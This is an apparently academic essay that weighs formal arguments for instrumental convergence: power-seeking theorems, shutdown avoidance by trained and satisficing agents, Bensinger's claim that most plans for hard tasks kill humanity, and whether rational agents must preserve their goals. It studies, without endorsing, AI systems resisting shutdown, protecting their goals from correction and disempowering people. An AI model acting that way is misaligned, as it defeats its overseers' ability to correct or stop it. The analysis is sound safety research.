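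Gallow's independence assumption therefore leaves out one of the main reasons an agent would want resources, which is that they let it reach results that differ in ways it cares about. Another reader of the draft objected similarly that we should expect agents to value similar worlds similarly. This seems right, but saying which worlds are similar requires assuming something about what the agent cares about.

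### When one position gives more power than another

Tarsney tries to assume less. In the decision trees described earlier, every position offers the agent a set of lotteries over final outcomes, one for each strategy it could follow from there. The more lotteries the agent can bring about, the more power it has. Tarsney places three conditions on a random utility function. Swapping the utilities of any outcomes must give an equally likely function, no region of possible utility functions may have zero probability, and the agent must almost certainly care about something. The utilities of different outcomes need not be independent.

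There are several ways to make "more lotteries" precise, and Tarsney proves a different result for each.

| Position X gives more power than position Y if … | When offered X or Y, a random maximizer is … |
|---|---|
| X allows every lottery that Y allows, and more | More likely to choose X |
| From any lottery in Y, X also allows small shifts of probability in every direction | Almost certain to choose X |
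| X allows more than Y after we relabel the outcomes in Y | At least as likely to choose X |
| X allows small shifts in every direction after we relabel the outcomes in Y | More likely to choose X |

The third result is weak because no suitable agent may want the extra option. In Tarsney's example, going up gives the agent a 1/2 chance of outcome 1 and a 1/3 chance of outcome 2. Going down lets it swap those two chances or shift even more probability to outcome 2. Going down offers more options, but agents who prefer outcome 1 will go up and those who prefer outcome 2 will go down, so random agents split evenly.

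Gallow suspects that results of this kind are trivial. If we define power as an ability that requires no sacrifice, it is bound to be useful, but so are free birthday candles, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to hoard those. Tarsney answers that these results also yield the earlier one about risk, that a maximizer will accept a small enough danger to reach X in the table's second row, but none to reach Y instead.

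Tarsney argues that survival is more powerful than death in the sense of the table's first row. A destroyed agent can affect nothing, so it has a single lottery, and a surviving agent could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing. In Gallow's model it can't, because a world in which the agent sits idle is different from one in which it no longer exists. The agent may prefer not to exist, for example if it hates using electricity. Tarsney admits that the argument needs some idealization. Whether it succeeds depends on whether we may ignore such differences, and the rule of maximizing expected utility doesn't settle that.

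Free information is useful for a similar reason, since an agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. The case for resources is less direct because it assumes that they help with any end the agent might have. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so Tarsney expects the stricter relations will seldom apply to them exactly.

### Agents that are easy or hard to please

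Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what random maximizers will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, and each of the others then has a chance of 1/6.

| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can boost one outcome |
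|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one thing it dislikes, while the other wants a better chance of the one thing it likes. Both are rational, and we could shuffle the outcomes without changing either row. To predict which position a random agent will choose, we have to know which kind of agent is more common, and we can't learn that from Tarsney's three conditions or from further work on the concept of power.

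An agent's choices are easier to predict when it can gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents in the table would then get an expected utility of 1, so neither could do better by choosing another option. No real option offers absolute power, but expected utility changes smoothly, so nearly absolute power is almost as attractive.

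How much an agent will risk for absolute power still depends on what it already has. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to an agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. If its present prospects are worth 1/3, it will make the attempt when the chance of success is above 1/3, but if they are worth 0.95, the chance must be above 95%. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence would be more useful for predicting the behavior of a system with a good chance of near-absolute power than of one in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't expect to gain it and seeking power is usually dangerous. Predictions then depend largely on how far future systems will surpass everyone else, which is a question about technology and politics.

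### From avoiding shutdown to catastrophe

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) raised five challenges to the theorems, and Thorstad's 2026 paper presses three objections to the work of Turner and colleagues. The first is that the theorems don't prove what the case for catastrophe requires, which is that systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. They suggest at most that systems will avoid being switched off. That might explain why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to take over, but it wouldn't explain why the system would try to.

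Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when or why power-seeking agents would disempower anyone else. By power they mean the ability to achieve a range of goals, and Thorstad observes that an agent could seek it to save the whales. Disempowering people might even reduce the agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

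The best reply appeals to conflict between goals. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza in which everyone is so meek that they would accept anyone's suggestion. Each person has absolute power over the order, so one person's power doesn't reduce anyone else's. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person could be sure of getting his choice only if the others couldn't block it. An agent whose plans conflict with ours would have a similar reason to weaken us. But we then need to assume that its goals conflict with ours, that it won't compromise, and that weakening us is worth the trouble.

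Thorstad's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats the theorems as an argument for catastrophe. It is weaker against the convergence thesis itself, because Bostrom's list of instrumental goals includes survival, and part of what he predicted is that agents would tend to avoid shutdown.

### A large and harmless place to go

Thorstad next asks what would happen if we replaced the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, and by the same theorems most reward functions make entering it optimal. In the opening example, replacing *a* with ten dream states would leave twelve places to settle. If every ranking of them is equally likely, the agent enters Dreamland five times out of six.

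Defenders of the theorems can accept this result, but then there is an easy way to make AI systems harmless. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but points out that it gives up the way of counting states that the theorems rely on. If ten dream states can count as one, we need a reason to count the states outside the dream separately.

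A plausible reason is that many of the goals we can imagine giving a machine depend on things that differ between the states outside Dreamland, such as how many paperclips exist, how many digits of pi the machine has found, and whether people are alive. Few goals depend on which sheep it is counting. For the same reason, a machine that wanted paperclips wouldn't enter Dreamland however large we made it, so Dreamland isn't a practical way to make such a machine safe.

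But this reply restricts the goals by assuming that the agent probably cares about the world outside, so we can no longer claim to be counting all goals equally. I think this is Thorstad's most instructive objection, because it exposes an assumption that is easy to overlook when a diagram shows shutdown as a single dot.

### The values an agent could have had

Thorstad's last objection is that what most relabelled versions of an agent's values favour doesn't show what the actual agent is likely to do. If an agent values shutdown more than anything else it could reach, most relabelled versions of its values favour staying on, but the agent maximizes the values it has, so it shuts down. Thorstad much prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. Swapping those two values would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become one. If we added blackmail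 and murder to the options, most relabelled versions would favour some crime, but no crime would become more likely.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that calling something true of "most" reward functions counts all the relabelled versions equally, when developers may be more likely to specify some than others because they try to choose good ones. They answer that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering that the theorems don't establish.

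A more direct reply is to count only the goals that training could have produced. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the set of goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume the agent learns one of them. They prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation.

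The opening example shows why this might be so. If training never involved *a*, *b* or *c*, the rewards are consistent with every ranking of the three, and the original count applies again. This approach improves on relabelling all of an agent's values because it leaves alone the values that training has fixed. Someone trained to help old ladies across the street will go on doing so in familiar streets, but we are uncertain what she would do somewhere quite different.

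Thorstad's point about learning still applies there. Two goals can both be consistent with the rewards without being equally likely. A child who has learned not to rob people in one town will usually not rob people in the next, even though the lessons were compatible with robbing everybody there. Thorstad expects a superintelligent system to have at least enough capacity for moral learning to see that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. But a system could know what people approve of without wanting to do it, so this expectation isn't a proof either. Both sides are now making claims about how trained systems extend what they have learned to new cases, and no theory of rational choice was designed to settle such claims.

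### Choosing a measure over goals

Every result in this section depends on a measure of how common different goals are. Turner and colleagues count relabelled rewards equally, Gallow draws the value of each world independently, and Tarsney allows any distribution that meets three conditions. A reader of Gallow's draft argued that every such measure is arbitrary except the distribution of goals that our actual training methods produce. When another reader doubted that the models matched reality, Gallow replied that any objection should be to how they spread probabilities over desires. Gallow asked what the right way would be, and defended the choice as a charitable reading of Bostrom, who holds that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal.

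This is a fair defence of Gallow's project. If someone argues from complete ignorance of an agent's goals, a critic may model that ignorance and see what follows. But ignorance doesn't determine a single measure, as Dreamland and the lamp illustrate, and Tarsney's attempt to avoid choosing one leaves many positions unranked. *The Veto Variable* derives the direction of an agent's incentive from premises about persistence rather than from a distribution over goals. That avoids this part of Gallow's criticism, but we then need to know how many real agents satisfy the premises.

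The opening example is simple enough to compare the assumptions directly. The agent in each row of this table maximizes expected utility perfectly.

| What we assume about its goals or situation | Chance that it stays on |
|---|---|
| Every ranking of *a*, *b* and *c* is equally likely | 67% |
| It cares only about the next moment, and is equally likely to prefer being on or off then | 50% |
| Shutdown comes in ten versions, and every ranking of all twelve outcomes is equally likely | 17% |
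| Shutdown comes in ten versions, but it doesn't care which one it gets | 67% |
| It can stay on only by winning a fight with even odds, and losing is the worst possible outcome | 33% |
| Training makes shutdown its favourite outcome nine times out of ten | 10% |

(The row about the fight gives losing a utility of 0 and draws the utilities of *a*, *b* and *c* evenly between 0 and 1.)

The answer runs from 10% to 67% under the same theory of rationality. To narrow the range, we need to know how patient the agent is, which outcomes it treats as different, what its training has made it want, and what it would have to risk. An agent with open-ended goals in the outside world and a safe way to keep working would be near the top of the range or above it, since a longer list of worthwhile outcomes raises the figure. Advanced AI systems may well be like that, but we need evidence about the systems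 to show it, and even a complete proof that rational agents maximize expected utility wouldn't provide that evidence.

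## Whether convergence needs a maximizing agent at all

No machine maximizes expected utility exactly, and the pressure towards coherence may leave machines well short of doing so. The case for convergence would be stronger if it also covered agents that choose carelessly, or if it didn't depend on how agents choose at all. Turner and Tadepalli tried to extend it to careless agents by assuming much less about how an agent makes decisions. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued that it doesn't depend on how agents choose, because he thinks the danger lies in the plans themselves, whoever carries them out.

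### Rules that follow a change of goal

The agent from the previous section can accept shutdown and get outcome *a*, or stay on and choose between *b* and *c*. Suppose it values *a* at 10, *b* at 5 and *c* at 0, so it accepts shutdown. If we swap the values of *a* and *b*, a maximizer will stay on and choose *b*. If we instead swap the values of *a* and *c*, it will stay on and choose *c*. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision process retargetable when its choices shift in this regular way as its goal changes.

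Their main theorem starts from all the versions of a goal that we can make by rearranging its values. Some of these versions make the agent more likely to accept shutdown than to stay on. The theorem requires *n* rearrangements that meet three conditions:

1. Each rearrangement, applied to any version that favours shutdown, makes the agent more likely to stay on than to accept shutdown.
2. The resulting goal is one of those under consideration.
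3. Two different rearrangements never produce the same goal, even if they start from different versions.

It follows that at least *n* times as many versions favour staying on as favour shutdown. This is because each version that favours shutdown can be matched with *n* versions that favour staying on, with no overlap between matches. In the example *n* is 2, which gives the maximizer's four-to-two split from the previous section. The paper also confirms a conjecture by Turner and colleagues that the tendency grows with the number of options. If one action leads to 500 times as many options as another, it is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

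These conditions don't require the agent to choose well. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the conditions hold for any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, as long as staying on offers *n* relabelled copies of what shutdown offers. The table shows how often the agent stays on under several rules, depending on what shutdown is worth to it.

| Decision rule | Shutdown worth 10 | Shutdown worth 5 | Shutdown worth 0 | Average |
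|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best outcome | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Draw an outcome at random twice and take the better draw | 44% | 67% | 89% | 67% |
| Take the worst outcome | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Ignore the values and pick any outcome at random | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Always accept shutdown | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

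A satisficer settles for any outcome that is good enough, which here means worth at least 3. Two of the three outcomes always meet that threshold. If shutdown is the bad one, the agent has to stay on. If *b* or *c* is the bad one, it chooses at random between shutdown and the remaining good outcome, so it stays on half the time. Averaged over the three cases, it stays on (1 + ½ + ½) ÷ 3, or two thirds, of the time, the same as the maximizer.

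The averages agree because every rule in the table, except the rule of always accepting shutdown, distinguishes between outcomes only by their value. Across all the ways of assigning values, each outcome is best, middling and worst equally often, so an agent following any of these rules ends up in each outcome a third of the time. Two of the three outcomes require the agent to stay on, so even an agent that always takes the worst outcome avoids shutdown two-thirds of the time, as often as a perfect maximizer does. The average therefore has very little to do with rationality.

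The results for individual goals differ more than the averages do. The satisficer favours staying on under two of the six versions of its goal and is equally likely to stay on or shut down under the other four. That satisfies the theorem, but from knowing that a satisficer rates shutdown above *c*, we can infer only that it might stay on or shut down.

### Accepting shutdown whatever the goal

An agent that always accepts shutdown is an exception. It might pursue its goal skilfully whenever nobody tells it to stop, but it accepts shutdown however its values are rearranged. Turner and Tadepalli use a "stubborn" rule of this kind as their example of a process that isn't retargetable. Their result therefore no longer requires the agent to maximize, but it still assumes that changing the agent's goal can change its decision about shutdown.

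Turner and Tadepalli expect capable systems to be retargetable because developers want algorithms they can direct to many different tasks. They illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with traps and treasures spread over many rooms. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, explores too poorly to learn to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards can send it anywhere else. Go-Explore explores far better and can discover what the other rooms contain, so developers should be able to send it after different items by changing the rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to seek power once they can learn how.

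This is plausible for tasks, but a useful system doesn't have to be retargetable in every respect. A taxi driver will take passengers to any address in the city, but she won't drive through a red light to reach any of them. Similarly, developers want to be able to redirect a system from *b* to *c*, but they gain little if changing its task can also make it ignore an order to stop. They would still have to train it successfully to obey that order whatever its task, and a system that accepts shutdown in familiar situations may not do so in new ones.

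Suppose an agent accepts shutdown regardless of its goal 40% of the time and maximizes the rest of the time. It still meets the theorem's conditions, because it stays on 60% of the time under four of the six versions of its goal. Under the other two it never stays on. Averaged over all six versions, it stays on only 40% of the time, so the agent usually shuts down even though most versions of its goal favour staying on.

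The result also depends on what the goals are about. Every rule in the table chooses among outcomes. An agent that instead picked at random between two buttons marked "shut down" and "stay on" would stay on only half the time. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the character starts with five possible moves. Suppose it will die unless it first climbs down the ladder. An agent that values moves for their own sake will usually prefer one of the other four, and die. An agent that values where it ends up will usually climb down, because it can reach many more places if it survives. Both agents are retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first kind of agent less worrying but also less useful.

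### Retargeting the training process

The "decision process" in the theorem can be a whole training procedure, which takes in rewards and produces a trained system. This is the theorem's main advantage over the earlier ones about optimal policies. The trained system doesn't have to maximize reward, or anything else. The theorem depends only on whether different rewards would have produced a system that behaves differently. It is compatible with Alex Turner's separate argument that reward shapes what a system learns without necessarily becoming its goal.

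Krakovna and Kramar used the theorem to derive their result about trained agents. They rely on the condition that the rearranged goal is also under consideration, and they consider only goals that fit the agent's training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, developers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training, and when the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. As with *a*, *b* and *c* in the previous section, training doesn't determine what the agent wants in situations it never met. If a new situation contains *n* states that a sufficiently patient agent could keep returning to, then *n*/(*n* + 1) of the fitting goals lead it to avoid shutdown, which is 90% when there are nine such states.

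However, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks at random one of the goals compatible with it, and that the agent then acts optimally. They also assume that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Their application of the theorem to trained agents therefore assumes a maximizing agent, even though the theorem doesn't need one.

Weakening the decision rule doesn't remove the problems with counting goals. Thorstad expects many of the objections to the 2021 theorems to apply to their extensions. The Dreamland objection clearly does, since a satisficer would usually enter Dreamland too. *The Veto Variable* defends a form of convergence but accepts that the theorem establishes nothing about any particular agent.

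### Whether the danger is in the plan

Bensinger tries to leave the agent out of the argument. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he considers the task of inventing fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed. He supposes that we draw a plan at random from all the plans that could be written in some formal language, weighted by length, and know only that it would achieve this task. He thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

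Bensinger argues that a plan usually can't succeed at a very difficult task without developing knowledge and technology that could be used for many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes steps to gather resources and eliminate threats. People are possible threats, because they might build a rival system, and their bodies, food, water and air are resources. Bensinger accepts that some successful plans are safe, but thinks the vast majority are not.

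Yudkowsky had defended a similar idea in a 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo. Ngo suggested that AI systems might understand the world much better than people do while being less "agentic", especially if developers trained them to solve intellectual problems rather than to achieve things in the world. Yudkowsky replied that everything a system outputs has effects in the world, and that the danger arises when a problem forces a powerful mind to think about subjects in which dangerous strategies are easy to find. He compared this to teaching a system to drive red cars, which inevitably teaches it to drive blue ones. The comparison supports the claim that hard tasks require dangerous abilities. But a system that can drive blue cars might still refuse to, so we also need to know what it does with its abilities.

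Zack M. Davis stated the general view in a group discussion by calling instrumental convergence "a fact about reality (about the space of possible plans), not AI psychology". If that were right, the argument wouldn't need a theory of rational agency or any other account of how machines choose.

Turner quotes this remark in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* to reject it. He agrees that reality determines which plans would work, but denies that it determines which plan a system picks. Suppose he is in a long hallway with a room full of bananas at one end and a room full of apples at the other. The doors are one-way and he has only a few minutes, so he can't eat both fruits, whatever his mind is like, but which one he eats, if any, depends on him.

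Turner uses "AI psychology" to mean anything that affects how a system computes its next action, including its goals and search methods. He argues that any claim about "most plans" needs a probability distribution over plans. If the claim is meant to predict what an AI will do, this distribution has to describe how the AI generates plans and selects among them. Drawing plans at random and keeping one that succeeds is already a method of selection. One commenter observed that "psychology" in this sense is a distribution over the ways a system might behave, and doesn't directly describe its inner workings. So Turner asks for much less than a theory of rational choice, but he still asks for a fact about the system.

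A small example shows why the distribution matters. Suppose a task has 1,000 possible plans. A hundred are dangerous, and each has a 50% chance of success. The other 900 are modest, and each has a 1% chance.

| How the system arrives at its plan | Chance that the plan is dangerous |
|---|---|
| It draws plans at random until it finds one that would succeed | 85% |
| It does the same, but 999 in every 1,000 plans it thinks of are modest | 5% |
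| It takes a plan with the highest probability of success | 100% |
| It rejects all dangerous plans | 0% |

The plans are the same in every row, and they determine how much success the system must give up to be safe. Turner calls this loss the alignment tax, and here it is the difference between 50% and 1%. The tax is high because of facts about the world, but whether the system accepts that loss depends on the system itself. Turner agrees that the danger would be in the task if no safe plan could achieve it, as with torturing everyone forever. When safe plans are easy to find, any danger comes from how the system chooses. Bensinger's example lies in between, since he thinks that a few safe plans exist.

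### Counting goals and counting plans

Turner also points out that Bostrom's claim is about most *goals*, while Bensinger's is about most *plans*. Bostrom varies what the agent wants and asks how often it would pursue the same means. Bensinger holds one difficult goal fixed, assumes that the agent achieves it, and makes a claim about most of the plans that would achieve it. Turner calls this success-conditioned convergence.

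Either claim could be true without the other. Nearly every plan that achieves whole-brain emulation might be deadly even if most possible goals are as easy to achieve as buying a stick of gum. Or most goals might give an agent a reason to stay on, as in the three-outcome example, even if it can reach *b* or *c* in many harmless ways. We can therefore learn little about agents with goals in general from evidence about how hard an ambitious project is. But Bensinger's claim may be more relevant to someone who expects developers to give AI systems very ambitious projects.

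Turner argues that both kinds of claim depend on psychology, and cites his own theorems as evidence. The theorems apply only to systems with certain ways of turning goals into actions, such as maximizing or satisficing, though he thinks some more realistic, less tidy ways of choosing may also qualify.

### Gas in two containers

A commenter on Turner's post agreed that a system's design matters in principle but thought this proved little. If two equal containers of gas are connected by an open sliding door and somebody closes it, the left container will almost certainly hold no more than 55% of the particles. Even with only 10,000 particles, the chance that it holds more is less than one in a billion billion. The obvious explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles are so uneven. In principle, a device could track the particles and open and close the door at the right moments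 to trap most of them on one side, but the explanation still holds in the ordinary case, and we don't need to study the person closing the door to give it.

The commenter suggested that the danger of AI plans might be similar. If most programs that would lead to whole-brain emulation would also kill humanity, that might be a good first explanation of why a particular AI killed humanity. The commenter didn't claim to know whether the two cases are alike, but thought Turner needed a better argument than the possibility of a safer way to choose programs. Turner replied that it is still wrong to attribute the danger to the space of programs *instead of* the way we select from it. He added that the importance of psychology varies with the task and its alignment tax. The commenter was happy to talk about the space itself if everyone understood that this assumed a roughly even distribution over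 programs.

A simple count can support a confident prediction about the gas because the particles constantly move and mix, which gives us a reason to treat all their arrangements as about equally likely, whoever closes the door. Nothing comparable mixes plans. A system that has learned from human writing will generate some plans far more often than others, and its developers will have rewarded some kinds of plan and penalized others. Training therefore resembles the device that controls the door, although we can't assume that training selects plans well.

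Bensinger offers a separate premise to fill this gap. He thinks current machine learning will produce systems more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans, though he concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. He argues that we normally trust ambitious plans because they are weak or come from human brains, and he expects neither to be true of advanced AI's plans. This is a reason not to assume that an AI's plans will be safe, but it doesn't show that they will resemble a random sample. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* raised a related objection, that training doesn't sample evenly even from the neural networks that perform well, because it favours simple ones. Turner likewise holds that counting arguments are invalid unless they account for what neural networks tend to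 learn.

He still leaves room for the weaker conjecture that training systems hard for success will, by default, make them choose dangerous plans, largely because so many of the plans that work are unsafe. The example with 1,000 plans shows how this could happen. Suppose the system that thinks of a modest plan 999 times in 1,000 chooses whichever of its ideas is most likely to succeed. If it considers ten ideas, the chance that it chooses a dangerous one is about 1%. If it considers 1,000, the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost 100%. A longer search is more likely to turn up a dangerous plan, which the system then chooses, even though each idea is no more likely to be dangerous than before.

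The best case for Bensinger's argument requires only a system that searches widely and selects plans solely for success, not an ideal agent with consistent preferences about everything. But this still assumes something about how the system chooses, since a system that reliably discarded dangerous plans would be as safe after considering 10,000 plans as after ten.

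## Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

A system that searches for successful plans needs a goal to determine which plans succeed, and Bostrom expects the system to protect that goal. This matters for safety because people who discover that they have given a machine the wrong goal will want to correct it. Goal protection is also the item on Bostrom's list that depends most on what we mean by "rational". People who disagree about what the word means can still agree that a chess robot can't play chess while it is unplugged. But if the robot drops the goal of playing chess, whether it has made a mistake depends on whether we judge it by its old goal or its new one.

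### Bostrom's reason and his exceptions

Bostrom argues that an agent will do more for its present goals later if it still has them. This argument applies only to final goals, because any sensible agent changes its instrumental goals as it learns. A traveller who wants to reach Rome gives up her plan to go by train when the drivers go on strike, but still wants to reach Rome.

Bostrom also lists four factors that could lead an agent to change a final goal on purpose.

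| Factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Social signalling | It makes keeping its word a final goal, so that others will trust it |
| Social preferences | Others care about what it wants, and it changes its goals to please or frustrate them |
| Preferences about its own goals | It wants to become the kind of agent that compassion motivates |
| Storage costs | It deletes part of its utility function because that part will almost never affect a decision |

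As an example of signalling, suppose a factory owner offers a paperclip machine a tool that would let it make 100 extra paperclips, in return for 20 of them afterwards. A machine that cares only about paperclips will keep all 100 once it has made them, so an owner who can inspect its goals will refuse the deal. If, for the sake of paperclips, the machine first makes keeping its word a final goal and lets the owner check, it ends up with 80 more paperclips than it would have had without the deal.

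In all four cases, the agent approves of the change based on the goals it already has. The exceptions therefore follow from the same reasoning as the rule, though they make it harder to predict that an agent will keep its goals.

In a footnote, Bostrom adds an exception that depends on the agent's decision rule. An agent that follows evidential decision theory judges an action partly by what the action is evidence for. It might adopt a final goal of helping similar agents elsewhere in the universe, because adopting it would be evidence that they had done the same. Bostrom notes that the agent could get the same benefit by acting *as if* it had the new goal.

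People are harder to fit into this pattern. Somebody who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that such people may already want to become someone who cares about another person in this way, or may want the experience of being a parent, which involves the change of goals. In either case, their current wants would again justify the change.

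### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that means-end rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian's goal is to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose the goal before the second day unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first. She knows this and doesn't press it.

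| | Does she have the goal? | Does she paint? |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Day 2 | No | No |

In one example, someone wants a blue wall on Day 1 and works on it. On Day 2 she stops, but by then she no longer wants a blue wall. Means-end rationality doesn't require anyone to take the means to a goal they don't have. According to Southan and colleagues, an agent that abandons its goal therefore doesn't "fail to take a required means for achieving a goal it has".

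They can accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, which is the usefulness claim applied to goals. They object to inferring the pursuit claim from this. If means-end rationality permits an agent either to keep its goal or to drop it, we can't infer from the agent's rationality that it will keep the goal. They aren't predicting that machines will abandon their goals.

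The argument concerns deliberate changes to goals. A machine might keep its goal because its programmers made the relevant code impossible to alter, but then its rationality isn't the reason. Deliberate changes don't rely on ends-rationality, which is choosing or revising final goals in response to reasons. Marian may stop wanting a blue wall without discovering that blue walls are ugly.

### Taking the means or giving up the end

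Philosophers disagree about what the means-end rule requires, and the two main readings treat a dropped goal differently.

On the wide-scope view, rationality requires that if you intend an end and believe you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, then you intend the means.

On the *narrow-scope* reading, if you intend an end and believe you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, then rationality requires you to intend that means.

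The wide-scope rule forbids intending an end and believing that some means is necessary for it while not intending that means. You can comply by intending the means, giving up the end or changing your belief. The narrow-scope rule requires you to intend the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* gives the example of a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. The narrow-scope rule requires him to intend the murder, but under the wide-scope rule he can instead give up his intention to stay in power.

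Cases like this are part of the appeal of the wide reading. *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* (Rippon 2011) begins with the worry that, if people have reason to take the necessary means to whatever they intend, their intentions seem to create such reasons automatically, however they came to have them. The ruler would then have a reason to kill merely because he intended to stay in power.

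If the wide reading is correct, it seems to support the timing problem, because giving up an end is one of the ways to comply. But critics object that this reading treats the three ways of complying as equally rational. The ruler would be less rational if he talked himself out of his belief about the rival than if he gave up power. Giving up an end can also look more like escaping the requirement than meeting it. For example, a student who leaves a course no longer has to finish the essay she needed to pass it, but we wouldn't say that she had done the work.

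The wide-scope rule also offers less freedom to an agent that can't change its ends. If the ruler can alter neither his ambition nor his belief, he can comply only by intending to kill. The encyclopedia discusses this as a problem for the view that we *ought* to comply, since the ruler would then apparently be obliged to intend a murder. Michael Bratman answers that we have a reason to be coherent only because we have a reason to govern ourselves, and the ruler can't govern himself where he can't revise his ends. Bratman accepts, however, that the rational requirement remains. Similarly, a machine that can't alter its goal and doesn't change its beliefs can satisfy the wide-scope rule only by intending the necessary means, as the narrow-scope rule would require. So the difference between the two rules matters most for machines that can rewrite their own goals, which are the ones Bostrom's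 argument about goal preservation is meant to cover.

### The day before the goal disappears

Critics of the timing problem reply that Marian makes her mistake on Day 1, when she decides not to press the button. She still has her goal then, and she knows that the wall won't be blue unless she keeps that goal. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to achieving it, and she refuses to take that means.

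If this is right, the scope of the rule matters less than when she loses the goal. Suppose she believes throughout that the wall will be blue only if she protects the goal.

| How she loses the goal | Wide-scope rule | Narrow-scope rule |
|---|---|---|
| She gives it up as soon as she considers the button | She complies | The rule no longer applies to her, though she never did what it required |
| She keeps it all day but lets it lapse overnight | She breaks the rule on Day 1 | She breaks the rule on Day 1 |

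In the second row, she spends a whole day intending an end while refusing a means she believes is necessary, and both rules forbid that.

Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself now of the means you will need later. If Marian threw away her paint on Day 1, she would wake up on Day 2 wanting a blue wall and unable to paint one. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If she loses the goal, she will no longer want a blue wall by the time she fails to get one.

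This answer assumes that means-end irrationality is failing to achieve a goal while you still have it. Critics reply that it is failing to take the necessary means, regardless of when the goal goes unachieved. Ordinary cases support the critics. Suppose a woman intends her house to go to her sister when she dies, believes this will happen only if she signs a will, and never intends to sign one. Her plan will fail when she is dead and no longer has any goals. By the reasoning behind the exception, she has done nothing irrational, since she never fails to achieve the goal while she has it. But she is a standard example of means-end irrationality. Southan and colleagues could reply that their exception doesn't cover her because signing a will isn't the same as keeping a goal, but they would then need another reason for treating the two cases differently.

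They could find one in the nature of intention. Many philosophers hold that you can't intend to do something if you believe you won't do it. If Marian decides not to press the button and knows what will follow, she believes that she won't finish the wall, so on this view she has already stopped intending to finish it. She is then in the first row of the table and doesn't violate the wide-scope rule. This defence works only if a goal is an intention. Marian could still *want* the wall to be blue after deciding not to press the button, and could rank the futures in which it is blue above the others. Writers on AI usually mean something like this ranking when they talk about a machine's goal.

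### Today's values and tomorrow's

When an agent ranks possible futures in which it has different goals, it needs to settle which goal does the ranking. Let *u*₁ be the utility function a machine has today and *u*₂ the one it will have tomorrow. It could score the next two days in either of these ways:

Present values: *u*₁(today) + *u*₁(tomorrow)

Later values: *u*₁(today) + *u*₂(tomorrow)

Suppose the machine's goal is to make paperclips, and it will make 10 today whatever it decides. Overnight, it can change its goal without using any time or resources. If it keeps its goal, it will make another 10 paperclips tomorrow. If it switches to cakes, it will bake 10 cakes and make no paperclips. It could also adopt a goal that gives every day 100 points whatever happens, and then it would do nothing.

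| Goal for tomorrow | Score by present values | Score by later values |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Cakes | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| 100 points for anything | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 100 = 110 |

A machine that judges a change of goal by the values it has now should keep its goal, as Bostrom expects. If it judges by the values it would have after the change, it has no reason to prefer the goal of making paperclips to that of making cakes, and it does best to adopt a goal it can't fail to satisfy. Both are ways of maximizing, so telling a machine to maximize doesn't determine whether it will keep its goal.

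Standard expected utility theory does settle the question, because the agent's utility function at the time of choice ranks complete outcomes, including what happens tomorrow. The bias towards preserving desires that Gallow derives, for example, applies to an agent that chooses by its present desires. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on work by Totschnig, gives the usual argument: an entity fixated on maximizing a utility function will never choose an action that it can predict would alter the function. "Never" is too strong, since a machine may get more paperclips by also caring about its promises. But without such an advantage, this kind of maximizer will turn down the cakes.

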